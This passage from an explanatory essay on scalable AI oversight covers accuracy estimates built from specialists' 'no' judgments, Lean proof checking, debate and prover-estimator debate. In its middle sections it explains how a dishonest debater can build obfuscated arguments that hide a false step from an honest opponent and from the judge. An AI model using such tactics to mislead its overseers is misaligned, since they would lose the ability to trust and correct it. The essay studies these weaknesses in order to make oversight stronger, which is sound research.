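If there are four branches and the system's answer matches the ruled-out one on 8 percent of questions, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.08, or 76 percent. Yin and colleagues write the formula using the rate at which the system avoids the ruled-out answer. Here that rate is 92 percent, which gives the same accuracy, 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 0.76.

A no carries less information than a full answer, so the method needs more noes to reach the same precision. Matching n full answers takes (1 + (K − 2) ÷ A) × n noes, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. With four options and 76 percent accuracy, that is about 363 noes for every 100 full answers. With 16 options and 20 percent accuracy, it is 7,100.

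Yin and colleagues tested the formula on benchmarks with known answers, averaging three runs of 300 noes each (120 for GPQA). GPT-5-nano answered the questions, except in maths, where GPT-4.1-nano did.

| Questions | Estimate from noes alone | Typical error in a single run | Accuracy from the full answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 77.0% | 8.0 points | 78.0% |
| MedQA (medical licensing) | 92.7% | 2.7 points | 92.7% |
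| GPQA (graduate science) | 59.2% | 9.4 points | 59.5% |
| Maths | 48.4% | 7.7 points | 44.2% |
| Maths, with written reasoning | 80.4% | 5.0 points | 83.9% |

The averages are close, but a single run could easily be off by several points. On a set of Japanese financial reports that the model had to sort into 16 industries, the typical error was about 16 points, too large for the estimate to be useful. On a larger version of the same set, the error fell to about 6 points.

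Yin and colleagues also gave the "no" judgments to programs that design AI workflows by trial and error. These programs normally need full answers to decide which designs to keep. The resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones in science, maths and medicine. For each task, though, the researchers scored the designs both with and without the correction in the formula and reported whichever version worked better, which slightly inflates the results.

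No specialists took part in the experiments. The researchers generated every "no" from the answer keys, so the results confirm the arithmetic but cannot show how reliably a real cardiologist rules out heart disease. The estimate is too high when specialists make the same mistakes as the AI system. Suppose the system's true accuracy is 76 percent, and half of its wrong answers would also fool the specialist responsible for them, who then says yes. Half of the matches disappear, and the estimate rises to 87.5 percent.

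The formula also assumes that the right answer is on the list. Yin and colleagues suggest using the method for debugging, with each engineer saying whether the fault lies in their own component. But a fault may arise from how two components interact, and then every engineer can truthfully say no. The system would be wrong whichever component it named, yet with four components the formula would put its accuracy on such cases at 25 percent. Asking all four engineers about the same fault would expose the problem, because all four would say no.

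In Yin and colleagues' method, each specialist answers one narrow question and nobody judges the whole. It therefore works like distributed decomposition with an expert on each part, although Yin and colleagues do not regard it as decomposition, since nobody splits the task itself. A benefit that depends on expertise is an advantage here because each question goes to someone with the relevant expertise. Suppose a task has four parts, and each of four specialists judges their own part correctly 95 percent of the time and the others' parts 60 percent of the time. If mistakes are independent, one specialist judging everything gets all four parts right about 21 percent of the time. If each judges only their own part, they get all four right about 81 percent of the time, and the gain comes entirely from their greater accuracy on their own parts.

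This lets people oversee work that none of them could judge alone, but only within what they collectively know. A good estimate of average accuracy also doesn't show which answers are bad. When a question has four options, ruling out one wrong option exposes a given wrong answer only a third of the time.

### Parts that a machine can check

When a part has no specialist, the remaining option is to turn it into something that takes no expertise to check. The extreme case is in mathematics. In Lean, a proof assistant, a mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules, without anyone having to understand the steps. In the step-checking model's terms, the program catches every flawed step and raises no false alarms, so accuracy does not fall as a proof grows from sixteen steps to sixteen million.

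Someone still has to understand the statement being proved. Suppose an AI system writes a program for sorting lists, along with a machine-checked proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that throws the list away and returns an empty one also satisfies that statement. The statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. This is easy to see once someone points it out, but a missing condition is much harder to notice in a statement that already has fifty.

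Other mistakes are invisible to someone who doesn't know the formal language. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). If somebody writes revenue and costs as natural numbers and profit as revenue minus costs, Lean will accept a proof that profit is never negative. An accountant who reads the formula would find nothing wrong with it. Testing the formula with revenue of 3 and costs of 5 would expose the mistake, much as the made-up pet owners exposed faulty database queries.

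Machine checking therefore moves the need for expertise from the proof to the statement, which is usually far shorter. But for many tasks, nobody can write the statement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a social-science study. The agent should not calculate hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build its paper around the most surprising one, but the person who assigned the study may never have said so. The full list of such requirements exists only in researchers' judgement, so a person has to judge whether the study meets them.

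### Wrong somewhere, but nobody can find where

If a person can judge only small pieces of a large argument, someone else has to find the piece that matters. Debate gives this job to an opponent who knows as much as the system that made the argument. But Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that some arguments defeat even an honest and knowledgeable opponent. They ran debates between people about physics problems, with judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the faulty step, a difficulty known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

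Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly establish that the number is not prime without finding either factor, but finding one could take impossibly long. The debater can split the possible factors below the number's square root into two ranges and claim that neither contains a factor. One of the two claims is false, but an opponent who could tell which would be well on the way to factoring the number. The debater then splits each range again. After about a thousand rounds, each range would hold a single candidate that anyone could test with suitable software, but there would be around 10³⁰⁰ candidates to test.

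Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a relevant statement A that is hard to settle and about as likely to be true as false, then asserts that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Exactly one of these assertions is false, and finding out which one requires settling A. The debater can then defend each assertion the same way, using a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, one of which is false. A judge who checked 100 at random would have less than a 10 percent chance of finding it.

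An argument with 1,023 true assertions and one false one looks almost identical to an honest argument with 1,024 true assertions. The honest opponent can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Being able to judge each assertion perfectly does not help, because the judge may never see the false one. Iterated amplification has the same problem. A tree of subquestions may include some that the model cannot answer, and nobody may be able to tell it from a good tree without expanding every branch.

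The prime-number argument at least looks suspicious, since a judge can learn that factoring is hard. Barnes and Christiano thought they could write obfuscated arguments without any such warning sign for every physics problem they were studying. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two examples had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and judges often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a final claim to side with the honest debater. But the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the obfuscated arguments, so we don't know how common the problem would be between AI debaters.

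### Why not write out the whole argument?

Nobody would have to guess where to look if the complete argument were written out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) describes debates in which an honest debater can always win with a manageable amount of computation. But the debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains. For a large piece of software, they would have to write documentation that answers every plausible objection to every part of the code.

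An argument that people can check may be vastly longer than the reasoning that produced the answer. A chemist who looks at a molecule and sees which side a reagent will approach from is relying on concepts and experience that took years to acquire. A layperson needs each of the chemist's judgements replaced by simpler ones. If every claim needs three simpler claims to support it, and it takes 20 levels to reach claims a layperson can check, there are about 3.5 billion claims at the bottom. A long computation may also be impractical to check even if every step is trivial, since a person checking a trillion steps at one per second would need more than 30,000 years.

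Some of the chemist's confidence may have no step-by-step justification. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often trust an approach because it has worked before, even though they could not show from simpler principles that it works. They think there are far more situations where an expert is justified in being 90 percent confident than situations where the expert could write, in a reasonable time, a supporting argument that a layperson could verify.

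Debate was supposed to avoid this by having the judge look at only one path through the argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, whenever a debate can settle a question, the judge needs to inspect only a tiny part of the transcript, and that this part grows with the logarithm of the question's length. Making the question a thousand times longer adds only a fixed amount of reading. In theory, then, the judge's time doesn't limit debate, but an honest debater with limited computing power may be unable to find the path that leads to the mistake.

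### Putting odds on the parts

In prover-estimator debate, the honest debater doesn't have to search for the part of an argument that is wrong. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and defends it. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, not which part is wrong.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely her answer is to be right. The higher his estimate, the more she earns.
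2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for her claim is too high or too low, then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice gains if these shift the odds of her claim in the direction she predicted, and loses if they shift them the other way.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with that one.
5. At the bottom, a person judges the last claim, and Alice gains or loses according to whether she was right about the direction of Bob's error.

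Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, and the stakes rise from round to round.

Suppose Alice's answer is false and rests on ten subclaims, all of which must be true. One is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that each has a 90 percent chance of being true and that exactly one is false, which makes her answer almost certainly wrong. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where it is true and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so on average she gains nothing. Bob's inability to find the flaw therefore no longer helps Alice if she can't find it either.

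The difficulty is that Bob can reject an honest Alice's true conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still give each a 90 percent chance of being true and insist that one is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is stable with constant ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. For the ten subclaims ρ is 10, so a 5 percent chance of error in each can add up to a 50 percent chance of error in the conclusion.

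A conclusion is much more stable when not all of its evidence has to hold. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is about 4. A 5 percent doubt about each study then produces at most about a 20 percent doubt about the conclusion, however the errors cluster. If only 50 of the 99 studies were favourable, a single error could overturn the conclusion.

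Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice receives at least a fixed minimum reward whatever Bob does, provided her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim in it correctly. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who uses little more computation than she does and keeps her average reward for wrong answers close to zero. They have since corrected an error in their first definition of stability, which had undermined the original theorem.

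"Not much more" depends on Alice using few subclaims at a time. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q here is the number of subclaims. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so nobody could apply the bound directly to 99 studies. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it gives a reason to expect that training will push Alice towards correct answers, but it doesn't show that any particular answer is correct.

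Li and colleagues, who all co-wrote the corrected paper on prover-estimator debate, have since removed some of these limits. In their protocol, Alice lists the studies that support her, and Bob picks one at random to examine more closely. If she lists 66 of the 99 and her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be false too, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one. If the argument is three levels deep, then for each question, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her, and 300 runs catch her about 99 percent of the time. If she lists only 50, she loses at once because her argument is too sensitive.

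### Fragile arguments that are true

Both protocols deal with obfuscated arguments by rejecting every fragile argument, including the sound ones. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the work, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of the problem. She argued that the original difficulty was telling honest fragile arguments from dishonest ones, and that it had always been possible to avoid being fooled by ignoring them all.

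This is a fair objection to the claim that the problem is solved, though a protocol that errs towards rejection is still safer than one that a dishonest debater can exploit. A much better protocol is also unlikely without new assumptions. Li and colleagues prove that, on the problems their protocol covers, no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning something that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect.

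Mathematical proofs are fragile, since one bad step ruins them, but Lean can check them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for uncertain evidence. Neither method covers a long chain of informal judgements that all have to be right. For example, a plan for making a drug in fifteen chemical reactions fails if any one reaction fails.

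### What the proofs assume about people

The theory represents the human judge as an oracle, a function that answers the simple questions at the bottom of the argument. Whatever the oracle returns counts as true. If people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, the theorems still hold, but the answer rewarded as "correct" is the one that follows from the misjudgement.

People also have to recognise whether a set of subclaims, if true, would establish the conclusion. Li and colleagues assume a simple rule that everyone accepts in advance, such as going with the majority of published papers. That rule fails if the papers share a mistaken assumption, as the ten safety papers might. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could tell that pieces of evidence are independent. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human input as a separate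 condition from a solution to obfuscated arguments.

The first attempt to train models with the protocol did not involve people either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models with one to eight billion parameters to play Alice and Bob on QuALITY questions, with larger models in place of the human judge. The models did not reliably learn either role. Alice's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and in one example from a trained model, Bob's probabilities stayed near 50 percent. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and doubt that size alone explains the failure. But models that cannot write a sensible subclaim are a poor test of this explanation. Guan and Hou also say that the result does not refute the theory, and they did not test obfuscated arguments.

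Real judges also make occasional mistakes, which may do more harm than one would expect. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that learn only from a judge's verdicts, without seeing the right answers. Suppose a system would make d mistakes before learning the task from a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels lead to roughly k mistakes plus a smaller term. The constructed cases are worst cases in which the debaters cooperate instead of competing, so they do not predict how prover-estimator debate would perform. But the judges in Ought's film-review experiment seem to have rejected nearly one in five sound steps, and nobody has shown what a system would learn from judges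 like that.
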